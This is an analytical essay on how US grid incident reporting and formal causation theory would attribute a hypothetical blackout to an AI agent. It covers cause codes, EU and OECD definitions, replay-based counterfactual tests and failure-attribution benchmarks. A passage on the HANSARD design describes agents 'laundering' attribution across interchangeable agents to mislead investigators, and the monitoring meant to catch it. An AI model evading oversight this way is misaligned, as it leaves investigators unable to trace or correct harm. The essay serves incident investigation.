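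The process is voluntary. The utility proposes a category for the event, from 1 to 5 by severity, and notifies one of the six regional bodies that work with NERC. After a planning call, if one is needed, the utility writes a brief report. It must also write a full event analysis report if the event is in Category 3 or above, or if the regional body asks for one. Lessons useful to other companies go into a separate document, and then NERC and the regional body close the event.

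The invented blackout, with 400 MW lost, would rank low on this scale. Category 2 includes unintended losses of at least 300 MW of firm customer demand for more than 15 minutes, and Category 3 starts at 2,000 MW. The utility would normally have to file only a brief report. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, asks for a draft within 10 days and a final version within 20. That is probably enough time to read the relay logs, but not much time to work out why a language model proposed 300 MW. The regional bodies also send formal notices to preserve data only for events in Category 3 and above. For lesser events, NERC tells utilities in general terms to capture relevant data, and a utility might not think to save the agent's records.

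### The cause codes

Analysts assign cause codes only after the reports are finished, because choosing a label early could bias the investigation. NERC's *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020) divides causes into seven main groups:

| Code | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Design or engineering | A relay threshold is set so that energizing a transformer trips the line |
| A2 | Equipment or material | A pump motor fails because of defective windings |
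| A3 | Individual human performance | A technician writes down a switching order incorrectly |
| A4 | Management or organization | A supervisor gives one worker too many tasks at once |
| A5 | Communication | Written instructions are ambiguous |
| A6 | Training | Workers get no practice on a task |
| A7 | Other | Lightning strikes, or a vendor does not follow up a known fault |

A further group, A8, is empty and open for future use. AX covers switches or software settings left in the wrong position, and AN means the analysts found no causes for a particular company. AZ covers reports that lack the information needed to determine a cause.

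Each group has two more levels of detail. In A2B6C04, A2 means an equipment or material problem, B6 means that something was defective, failed or contaminated, and C04 means that it had reached the end of its life. NERC intends the code for equipment that the owner knew was near the end of its life and chose to keep running. One example is a control-center server that stops working after the vendor stops supporting its operating system. For obsolete software, though, NERC warns that this code describes what happened rather than why, and sends analysts to the management codes for the reason. Penney goes further and calls aging a catch-all term for slow processes such as corrosion or wear, not a cause.

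A complete seven-character code can still leave the cause unidentified. Penney distinguishes a failure mode, such as relay contacts that fail to close a circuit, from the mechanism behind it, such as dirt on the contacts. According to a note on the slide, 60% of cause analyses stopped at the failure mode.

An event can have many contributing causes but, by definition, only one root cause. Analysts may assign only codes that the report supports with evidence. At WECC, at least three experts code each event separately before they meet to compare answers. WECC does not pass the results to its enforcement staff, because NERC bars using them to check compliance. This separates finding the cause from assigning blame and presumably makes utilities more candid.

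Penney's worked example resembles the invented case. Lightning strikes a line, and the line's relays correctly trip it. Relays on two other lines then trip those lines incorrectly. Penney divides the event into three separate "primary effects" and codes the first as weather (A7B1C01). The second came from an overly sensitive relay setting that an engineer had worked out in 2002. The engineer had since retired and nobody could reconstruct the reasoning, so Penney gives the root cause as AZB1C02, the code for an old decision whose context is unavailable, and lists the setting itself as a contributing design cause. The third came from a wiring error in the original design, which both a reviewer and the commissioning tests had missed.

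An AI agent that kept no record of its reasoning would leave investigators in much the same position as the retired engineer did. The code would be accurate, but anyone who later searched the database would find a gap in the information and no sign that software had chosen the number.

### Attributes, and the missing entry for AI

NERC also tags events with attributes, which are separate from causes, and one event can have several. A switching error during maintenance that leads to a relay failure and a loss of customers would get at least four: Maintenance, Switching, Failed Equipment (Relay) and Loss of Load. NERC has expanded the list as analysts found new things to count. In February 2020 it added four attributes, including "Cyber Security", which applies if the report indicates a cybersecurity issue.

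The attributes set different tests. An event gets the Energy Emergency Alert tag if such an alert, the official warning that power may run short, was in force at the time. This tests for involvement, meaning that the thing was present or active in the chain of events. The tag for automatic generation control (AGC) applies only if an AGC failure caused or contributed to the event. That is a test of contribution, because the event must have been less likely or less severe without the failure. An attribute for AI could use either test, and the two would produce very different counts.

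No such attribute or code currently exists. NERC said it would review the manual every year, but the February 2020 revision seems to be the latest published, and neither of its lists has an entry for AI. The event analysis process is now at version 5.0, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) links to. That assessment draws on another database, for relay misoperations, which has its own cause categories.

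### Coding the 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). It is a good test case because software, people, trees and a relay all contributed to it.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost the alarm function in its control room at 2:14 p.m. The operators saw no sign of the failure on their screens, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The company's computer staff dealt with failing servers but did not make clear to the operators that the alarms had stopped working. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and their power moved to other lines. The regional coordinator could have caught the problem with its state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered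 measurements. But an analyst there had switched off the program's automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to switch them back on.

At about 4:06, a relay on the overloaded Sammis-Star line measured high current and low voltage, which resembled a distant short circuit, and tripped the line. Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that this cut the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio and set off the cascade.

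NERC did not have its cause codes until 2012, but an analyst could apply them to these facts roughly as follows:

| What happened | Codes that fit | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm software stopped without warning | A2B6C07, software failure; A1B2C08, errors not detectable | Alarm Problem; Energy Management System |
| Computer staff did not tell operators | A5B4C01, communication between work groups | Verbal Communications |
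| Lines touched trees | A7B1C04, other natural phenomena; A4B1C01, management policy not defined or enforced | Vegetation |
| Analyst left the state estimator's automatic runs off | A3B1C03, mental lapse | Human Performance |
| Relay tripped a line that had no fault | A1B2C01, design did not consider all scenarios | Unintended Relay Actuation |

Choosing one root cause from this table would be difficult. NERC accepts that the overall root cause of a large event often cannot be determined, and it lets analysts code parts of the event separately. Several of the codes are also provisional, because NERC calls software failures and natural phenomena "occurrences" rather than true causes. An analyst who reaches "software" or "tree" still needs to look for the underlying cause.

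The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) sorted the causes into four groups: inadequate system understanding, situational awareness, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. The well-known failure of the alarm software falls under situational awareness, and no group is named for software. In NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), investigators checked that each cause they listed was a necessary condition, and wrote that blaming a tree for touching a line "serves no useful purpose". They placed responsibility on the people and organizations in charge of keeping trees away from lines.

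This is a sensible way to prevent blackouts, because it identifies causes a utility can change, such as its tree-trimming schedule. If an AI agent were involved, investigators trained in this tradition would probably focus on whoever installed it, gave it permissions and failed to check its work, rather than on the agent itself. They might be right to do so, but people would learn very little about AI from the official record.

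### Four honest ways to file the invented case

Several accurate reports on the invented blackout could leave AI out of their cause codes. If the utility focuses on the operator, who accepted a bad value among 40 suggestions, it would naturally choose A3B2C03, the code for an error made because too much was going on. NERC wants human-error codes paired with codes for whatever in the system allowed the error, so an analyst might add A4B4C07, the code for too many concurrent tasks.

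An engineer who started from the stale reading would choose A2B7C02, for poor data transfer between pieces of equipment. A manager might ask why the utility let software propose protection settings, which leads to the change-management codes, such as A4B5C04, for risks that nobody reviewed properly before a change. A hurried report might blame only the lightning. NERC has a code for such reports, AZB2C03, because a grid should survive a single lightning strike on a single line.

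None of these codes describes the agent's mistake well. The examples under A2B6C07, software failure, involve programs and computers that crashed, hung or ran out of space, whereas the agent ran smoothly and produced a wrong number. The closest description is A3B2C05, which covers someone who misreads a situation and so applies the wrong rule, but A3 codes are only for people. The design code A1B2C01 would apply if the agent's makers never considered a frozen sensor, but it is no more specific to an agent than to a badly set relay.

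The attributes would include Lightning, Loss of Firm Load and Human Performance. They could also include "SPS/RAS Misoperation", which analysts may use if a remedial action scheme had incorrect settings. The label would then attribute the misoperation to the scheme, even though the scheme followed its settings exactly.

The utility could still describe the agent in the text of its brief report. But Penney notes that the Texas regional body does not publish reports on minor events. It analyzes them for trends and looks for lessons to share anonymously. NERC wants no vendor-specific information in those lessons unless someone has discussed it with the vendor. An outside researcher could therefore read every published lesson without learning that an AI product was involved.

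### A new cause code or a new attribute

NERC could fill the gap by using the empty A8 group for AI. The lower levels could then separate an agent that relied on stale data from one that chose the wrong tool or exceeded its permissions, which would be far more useful to engineers than "software failure". NERC has added codes before, including a set for vendor problems in 2014. It has also created a new list where the old one did not fit. Enforcement cases now use separate codes instead of the event analysis codes, according to NERC's *ERO Enterprise Cause Coding User Guide* (2024).

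"AI agent" fits poorly among the existing groups because it names a kind of thing, while most of them name a kind of deficiency. An agent can fail because of a design error, bad data or poor supervision, and each of these already has a code. One analyst might file an event under A1 and another file the same event under A8, which would make both counts unreliable. A code for AI would also encourage analysts to stop investigating too early, because "the agent did it" is a failure mode in Penney's sense, like "the contacts stuck". A badly defined category would be hard to correct, because NERC promises that codes will not "go away".

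An "AI agent involved" attribute avoids most of this difficulty. It could be recorded alongside any cause code, so an analyst would not have to decide whether the agent or the operator was more to blame. An analyst could search for all tagged events and then read the cause codes to see what went wrong in each.

The main objection is that involvement is too easy a test to meet. If agents become common in control rooms, one will be running during nearly every disturbance, and the tag will be as uninformative as "computers were in use". A newspaper could then report a surge in AI-related blackouts when utilities had simply bought more AI. The tag also depends on the utility noticing and reporting the agent, which may be hidden inside a vendor's product.

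Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring the Truth*, an opinion piece, argues that many control system incidents were never labeled "cyber" and that NERC's published lessons avoid the word. Its author has a position to defend, and "cyber" is itself hard to define. Still, a utility with an expensive AI contract might well avoid the word "AI" in the same way when it describes an incident.

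On balance the attribute looks better, provided that the brief report also includes two questions. The first is whether a learned model selected an action in the chain of events, or a proposal that someone acted on. The second is whether the utility has evidence that this made a difference, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. A brief-report template is much easier to change than a cause code, and the utility can usually answer the first question within 20 days even if it cannot answer the second.

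### Definitions that start from AI

Some international schemes start with the AI system and then look for harm it led to. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists disruption of critical infrastructure among them. The invented blackout qualifies because the agent's proposal led to it indirectly, through an operator, a lightning strike and an overloaded line. The blackout could therefore count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition without being recorded as one in NERC's database.

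The word "indirectly" makes the OECD's definition hard to limit. If a learned demand forecast had also been slightly wrong that evening, and the dispatch program had put a little more power on the lines as a result, the forecast would arguably have led indirectly to the blackout too. But NERC's analysts would need evidence in the report before they could list the forecast as a cause. The OECD's AI incident monitor relies on news coverage, so it would probably miss an event that appeared only in an unpublished brief report.

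The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase to define a "serious incident" but requires more severe harm. For infrastructure, the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". A blackout that ends in a few hours might not qualify unless it also caused a death or serious damage to property. Article 73 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the invented case, if the agent counted as high-risk, the duty to report would probably fall on its vendor and not on the utility that had the blackout.

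As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The postponed chapter contains the rules on logging, including the duty to keep logs for at least six months. The duty to report incidents therefore applies well before the duty to keep the records that would explain them. The same chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a vendor might argue that it does not have to report anything yet.

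American cyber rules are written with an intruder in mind. According to Texas RE's *Cyber Security Incidents*, the grid's reliability standards define such an incident as a "malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises certain protections, disrupts a grid control system, or attempts either. Utilities report these incidents to an industry information-sharing center and, in some cases, to CISA, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*. An agent that proposes a bad setting through its normal account is not malicious, and in the invented case nobody would have found the change suspicious, because an operator approved it. If the agent had entered the value itself, an engineer who found the unexplained change might well have reported it. The event could then have been recorded as a cyber incident through a misunderstanding, and perhaps removed from the record once someone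 identified the agent.

The US Department of Energy's form for grid emergencies, DOE-417, is due within hours or by the next business day, depending on the event. An older version of the filing page, DOE's *Electric Emergency Incident*, had utilities tick a cause "if known or suspected", so the answer was a first impression rather than a finding. The categories have also grouped very different events together. E&E News' *‘Cyber event’ disrupted U.S. grid networks* reports that a Michigan utility filed one type of notice after a trainee accidentally blacked out about 15,000 people, and that another company later filed the same type for a cyber event. The department has since added sub-categories of cause for some incidents, according to the American Public Power Association. One of the form's criteria still concerns damage from "actual or suspected intentional human action", which would not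 describe an agent acting on its own.

In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues tried to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain, with input from 23 experts. They conclude that the boundary between AI and non-AI security incidents "remains difficult to define". Part of the difficulty is that agents act through ordinary software. A log might show that a user clicked on a certain area of a web page, but not the important fact that an agent pressed "approve". They call this the semantic gap. On a grid, the equivalent would be a control system log that correctly records an armed amount changing from 600 to 300 under the operator's name but does not mention the agent.

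Their proposed report would fill in much of what is missing by recording the agent's messages and reasoning, the source of each piece of data, the tools it used, and how much autonomy it had both on paper and in practice. They wrote it for security incidents, but they suggest that the description of the agent could also be used when an AI caused harm without an attacker. Most of it would help in the invented case, especially the source of the stale reading. But a utility could hardly assemble the report after an incident unless it had already been keeping those records.

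### The official record so far

As of early December 2026, no published official investigation of a grid or plant incident appears to have named an AI agent as a cause. The inquiries into the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, for example, dealt with voltage control. The closest public dispute, over whether an AI coding agent or its user caused an outage at Amazon, concerns cloud computing rather than operational technology.

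The most likely explanation is that agents have had few chances to cause an incident, because little of the AI that utilities are known to use controls equipment. But an agent's part in a small incident could easily have been recorded in a brief report that nobody outside the industry has seen. A large incident would be harder to hide, but it would take a long time to explain. The final report on the 2003 blackout took almost eight months.

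## What it means for an AI agent to have contributed

The test of contribution is whether an incident would have been less likely or less severe without what the agent did, and the answer depends on which alternative the investigator uses for comparison. In the invented blackout, the agent proposed 300 MW, the scheme shed 300 MW, and that was too little. The alternative could be that nobody touched the setting, that the old procedure set it, or that a second agent stepped in. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several tests for claims of this kind, which suit different stages of an investigation.

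### Involvement and the but-for test

Involvement is the weakest claim about an agent's part in an incident. An agent was involved if it summarized alarms for the operator a minute before the lightning strike, even if the summary was correct and changed nothing. Involvement is too weak to serve as a finding, but investigators need to test for it early so they can decide whose records to save before anyone knows what mattered.

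The usual next step is the but-for test, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes as standard in law. A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. For the invented case, the relevant facts fit in one line:

blackout = lightning AND agent's proposal AND operator's acceptance

If any one of the three were missing, the blackout would not happen, so all three are but-for causes. The but-for test doesn't rank them, but this isn't a flaw in itself, since a utility could prevent the next blackout by changing either the agent or the approval procedure.

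A finding that "the agent caused it" does not explain what led the agent to make its proposal. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort such causes into three kinds. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent received, and cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. In the blackout, the frozen reading was a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to notice it was a cognitive error. If the code around the model did not check how old a reading was, that was a system factor.

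### Causes with a backup

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else was ready to cause the same harm. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a definition for such cases in 2001, and Halpern has revised it since. Under the 2015 version, X is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

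1. X and the harm both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, W, such that if we hold W as it actually was and change X, the harm does not happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing does not count as the cause.

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not pass this test, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when we remove his throw, whichever other facts we hold as they were.

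Earlier versions let an analyst set other facts to values they never had, which led to odd results. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 17–2. Under those versions, adding a third candidate who gets no votes would make the two people who voted for the loser count as causes of the winner's victory. Holding facts only at their actual values removes this problem.

The revised definition can still produce awkward results when contributions add up. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only the larger polluter is, although the law would typically count the other as a contributing cause. If 50 kg is enough, neither company is a cause by itself, only "part of" a joint cause. Two agents that each trimmed the armed amount would pose the same problem.

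The answer also depends on which facts the analyst includes in the model. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, it leaves out the fact that Billy's rock missed. The analyst then cannot hold that fact fixed, so the definition treats Suzy and Billy alike. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and tries to show only that this one is useful.

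### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how much each cause mattered. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

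The degree of responsibility is helpful for judging redundancy. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with a degree of 1 is critical, so a fault-tolerant design should have no component with a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. The measure is less helpful for the invented blackout, where the agent's proposal, the operator's acceptance and the lightning each have a degree of 1 because changing any one of them would have prevented it. These degrees are not shares of the blackout, and they do not show that the agent mattered more than the weather. They also depend on the model, as causation itself does. For example, Suzy's degree is 1/2 in the simple model of the bottle and 1 in the more detailed one.

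In this theory, blame is separate from responsibility. It is the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected to have, given what they knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An operator who could not have known that a reading had frozen could similarly have high responsibility and low blame.

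### HANSARD, or causation by replay

These definitions assume that someone can write down how each fact depends on the others. Engineers can do this for a relay, but nobody can write an equation for what a language model would have proposed if one reading had been different. In HANSARD, the design Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, investigators instead replay the recorded inputs through the system with one element changed and see whether the outcome changes.

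This requires good records. HANSARD starts from the assumption that the agents under investigation, or someone who has compromised them, may try to mislead investigators. Its main concern is "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Recording therefore happens outside the agents' reach, at five points that they cannot avoid if they are to act at all:

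- calls to the model
- calls to tools
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- handing a task to another agent

Each recorder numbers its entries and links them cryptographically, so investigators can detect deleted or altered entries. An agent's own explanation goes into the file but does not count as evidence of a cause.

Before the system starts work, the organization that runs it seals a "readiness profile" that lists the channels it records, the known channels it does not, and the data it will keep for replay. While the agents work, monitoring software reads the same records. If an entry is missing, or untrusted content reaches an agent's memory unchecked, the software can hold an action until a person approves it.

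For the replay itself, investigators need the model version, the random seed and settings, and every response from a tool. The recorded responses stand in for the real tools, so a replay cannot change anything in the world. Investigators run the event many times as it was, and many times with an element X suppressed, so that the rest of the system receives nothing from X. The effect of X is:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm with X suppressed)

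The other agents remain free to react to X's absence. This makes v a but-for test expressed as a probability, and it misses backups for the same reason. HANSARD therefore adds a contingent effect, which repeats the calculation with a set W of other events pinned at their recorded values:

v_W(X) = P_W(harm) − P_W(harm with X suppressed)

X is an actual cause if it occurred and some choice of pinned facts W gives a clear effect, with the lower end of the 95% interval above a threshold stated in the finding. This is Halpern's 2015 definition with replay in place of equations. Sardianos and colleagues report how many agents' inaction they had to pin, but they do not convert that number into a degree of responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's formula, k counts facts changed from their actual values, and pinning keeps facts at those values. Investigators search only up to a stated size of W.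 If they find nothing, they report that no cause was found within that limit, which does not exonerate anyone.

The last measure is the synergy residual:

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents)

The measure compares the harm averted by removing all the agents with the total averted by removing them one at a time. A value near 1 means that no agent was decisive alone but the combination was. A value of zero or below suggests that agents were decisive individually, as in a chain of agents where each could have prevented the harm.

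The strength of the records limits what investigators may claim:

| Tier | Evidence | What a finding may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | Sealed records, with proof that none were altered or removed | What the system recorded, and advice on fixes |
| E2 | E1 plus replay, with intervals and the limits of the search | A cause |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from other organizations | A cause, and the person or organization behind the agent |

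A utility that sealed no records beforehand could not get above E0, however thoroughly it investigated afterwards. Its investigators might correctly suspect the agent, but these rules would not let them call the agent a cause.

Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system" and report no implementation or experiment. Nobody has calibrated ρ or studied how it behaves when a system is partly redundant and partly a chain. The resources needed to record and replay everything in a busy system are also unknown.

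In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built a replay tool and used it to test some of the underlying ideas on synthetic cases with known answers. The tool found the decisive step in a three-step run. In another case, the failure needed two steps to go wrong together, and the tool gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. These results show that the arithmetic works, but not that the method would work on a real agent in a control room.

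### The invented case in numbers

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose investigators have the agent's full record and a simulation of the grid, and run the evening 100 times. The agent's random choices vary from run to run, as do details of the grid that no instrument recorded. The simulated operator accepts whatever the agent proposes. The blackout happens in 97 runs. The investigators then suppress the agent, which leaves the scheme armed at 600 MW, and the blackout happens in 5 runs out of 100:

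v(agent) = 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92

A rough 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 0.97, so the agent's proposal was a cause by almost any threshold. Suppressing the operator's acceptance would also leave 600 MW armed, so its effect is also 0.92. The two effects add up to 1.84, more than the whole blackout, because both actions were necessary.

The investigators can't tell from the figure of 0.92 whether it mattered that the software was AI. Suppose that, before the utility bought the agent, a computer armed the scheme using the engineers' table of flows and amounts. The investigators run a third set of replays, using the old table with the same stale reading. The reading shows too little flow, so the table also arms too little. Because the table rounds up slightly, the second line is saved in a few more runs, and the blackout happens in 90 out of 100.

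The marginal contribution is the difference between what happened and what the replaced controller or operator would have produced from the same inputs:

marginal contribution = 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07

The agent was a cause of the blackout, but its being an AI made little difference. The old table would probably have made the same mistake, because the main problem was the frozen reading. Even the 0.07 is uncertain, because with 100 runs in each set its 95% interval is about 0 to 0.14. Narrowing that to roughly 0.05 to 0.09 would take about 1,000 runs in each set.

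The marginal contribution can also be negative. If the agent detected frozen readings about half the time and the table never did, the blackout might happen in 50 replays with the agent and 90 with the table. The agent would still have caused the actual blackout if it missed the frozen readings that night, but it would have been safer than the table it replaced.

### A second agent on standby

Suppose the utility also keeps a standby agent, which reviews the settings only if the first agent makes no proposal. From the same stale reading it would make the same cut. On the night of the blackout it does nothing, because the first agent has already acted. The replays now come out as follows:

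| Suppressed | Blackouts in 100 replays | v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | – |
| First agent | 95 | 0.02 |
| Standby agent | 97 | 0 |
| Both agents | 5 | 0.92 |

A but-for test would practically clear both agents. The synergy residual exposes the problem:

ρ = (0.92 − 0.02 − 0) / 0.92 ≈ 0.98

To find out which agent caused the blackout, the investigators suppress the first agent and keep the standby idle, as it actually was. Blackouts then fall to 5 in 100. The contingent effect is 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, so the first agent was an actual cause. The standby was not, because it made no proposal that night.

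If the second agent had instead been a checker that had to approve every proposal, suppressing either agent would have left 600 MW armed. Each agent would then have a v of 0.92, and ρ would be (0.92 − 1.84) / 0.92 = −1.

HANSARD divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which investigators could remove the agents. This works less well with a standby. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defends the same approach as fair because an agent's share reflects its contribution. The first agent adds 0.02 if removed first and 0.92 if removed second, for an average of 0.47. The standby adds 0 if removed first and 0.90 if removed second, for an average of 0.45. The method would therefore assign the standby nearly half the responsibility for a blackout on a night when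 it did nothing. That might be a fair warning about the design, since the standby was just as likely to make the mistake, but it describes what happened poorly.

A high ρ doesn't prove bad intent either. Utilities routinely install backups, and Sardianos and colleagues concede that redundancy built for reliability looks just like laundering.

### When a replay differs from the original run

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a replay may not reproduce the original output. Shah explains that hosted models vary even at their least random setting, because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way providers group requests. A model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, replayed exactly.

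Variation alone does not invalidate the method, because v compares frequencies and does not need identical runs. But investigators must check that unaltered replays behave like the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how this can go wrong. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored each snapshot five times, and continued each run with a fixed program and no language model. Tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

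The five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate, and at 20 with the higher one. The snapshots had left out the program's position in a sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final outcomes had never differed, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed the error. Several published methods replay agents' runs, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reports a measured match with the original.

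Restarting an agent can also change the result, even when its action stays the same. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the restarts succeeded. An investigator who had changed something at that step might have credited the change with the success. Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of these "placebo" restarts from their scores. HANSARD has a similar safeguard, because both terms of v come from replays.

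Fresh replays can understate the agent's contribution when its error is rare. If the agent would propose 300 MW only one time in five, fresh replays would produce the blackout in about 23 runs out of 100, and v would drop to about 0.18, even though the agent's proposal caused the actual blackout just as surely as before. Investigators can avoid this by keeping the recorded proposal in the unaltered runs and letting chance vary only what comes after it. The utility can still use the lower figure to judge how likely the agent is to repeat the mistake.

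If the vendor has changed or withdrawn the model, there is no good answer, and Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim.

### The choice of baseline

The same blackout gave both 0.92 and 0.07, so a critic can fairly object that the choice of baseline decides the result. The formal theory has a similar problem. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone do not settle what counts as a cause, and added a theory of what normally happens. In one puzzle, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Most people deny that this saved the drinker, but earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition implied that it did, because they allowed a comparison with a poisoning that never took place.

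It is best to state the baseline with every number. Comparing the incident with what would have happened if the agent's action had been suppressed tests whether the action mattered. Comparing the agent with the old table tests whether it mattered that an AI had the job. In a dispute, the vendor will want the comparison with the old table and its stale reading, while an injured customer will want a comparison with an engineer who would have noticed that the reading was stale. Both comparisons can be legitimate, but a report that gives a single figure without its baseline can mislead.

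The marginal contribution has two further weaknesses. Some agents do work that nobody did before, so there is no replaced controller to compare them with. Comparing an agent with the controller it replaced on the same inputs also hides any change in how often the work gets done. If engineers used to review a setting twice a year and an agent reviews it every evening, the agent has far more chances to act on a bad reading.

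The choice of formal definition can matter as much as the baseline. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested a Halpern–Pearl definition on simulated card games. Correcting two flaws in the definition changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that there is no single best way to attribute blame, because the desirable properties conflict. The theory therefore doesn't justify giving a degree of responsibility to two decimal places.

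### What people count as responsible

Formal measures also do not reliably match human judgments. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study with human subjects in which none did so consistently. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes earlier, more encouraging experiments in which people judged the members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgments better than a simple counterfactual test did.

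People may also judge an AI and a person differently for the same act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI, so that each gave the same instruction or made the same decision. After the swap, participants judged the human more causal and more blameworthy. In some scenarios, though, they assigned more causality and blame to whichever one carried out the hacking.

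If people judge software more leniently, a measure that matched their judgments would reduce the agent's part in the blackout just because it is software. That would be odd in an investigation of causes. Human judgments matter more in deciding who should pay or face punishment, which HANSARD leaves to others.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

An agent can take hundreds of steps in an evening, so investigators will want software that finds the one that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents working on everyday research questions. In each failure, the decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15%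 to 30% of their own labels. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and only 14.2% in naming the right step.

Better records improved these results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested methods on 220 failures with full records of what each agent read and wrote. The main method found the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. A version that could also rerun the system found the right step 33.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. A grid operator could expect the same problem, because a log of only the agent's outputs would show the proposal of 300 MW but not the frozen reading behind it.

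Later benchmarks are much larger, but their scores need careful interpretation. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, has 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Each error's label has been tested, because inserting the error changed the outcome. But insertion can also leave cues that reveal where the error is, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in Who&When Pro. In the benchmark's ALFAgent runs, for example, no reasoning follows the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

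*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar shortcut. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. But it did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. In their own collection of customer-service runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. Most of the others were omissions, where the agent stopped before finishing the job and no single action had ruined it.

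Without using labels, Canale and Soulis took 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and asked 13 recent models to replace one action in each. The original agent then continued from there. The top model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra came eighth but would have come first if the score had measured agreement with the other models about the faulty step, so that agreement is evidently a different skill from fixing the failure.

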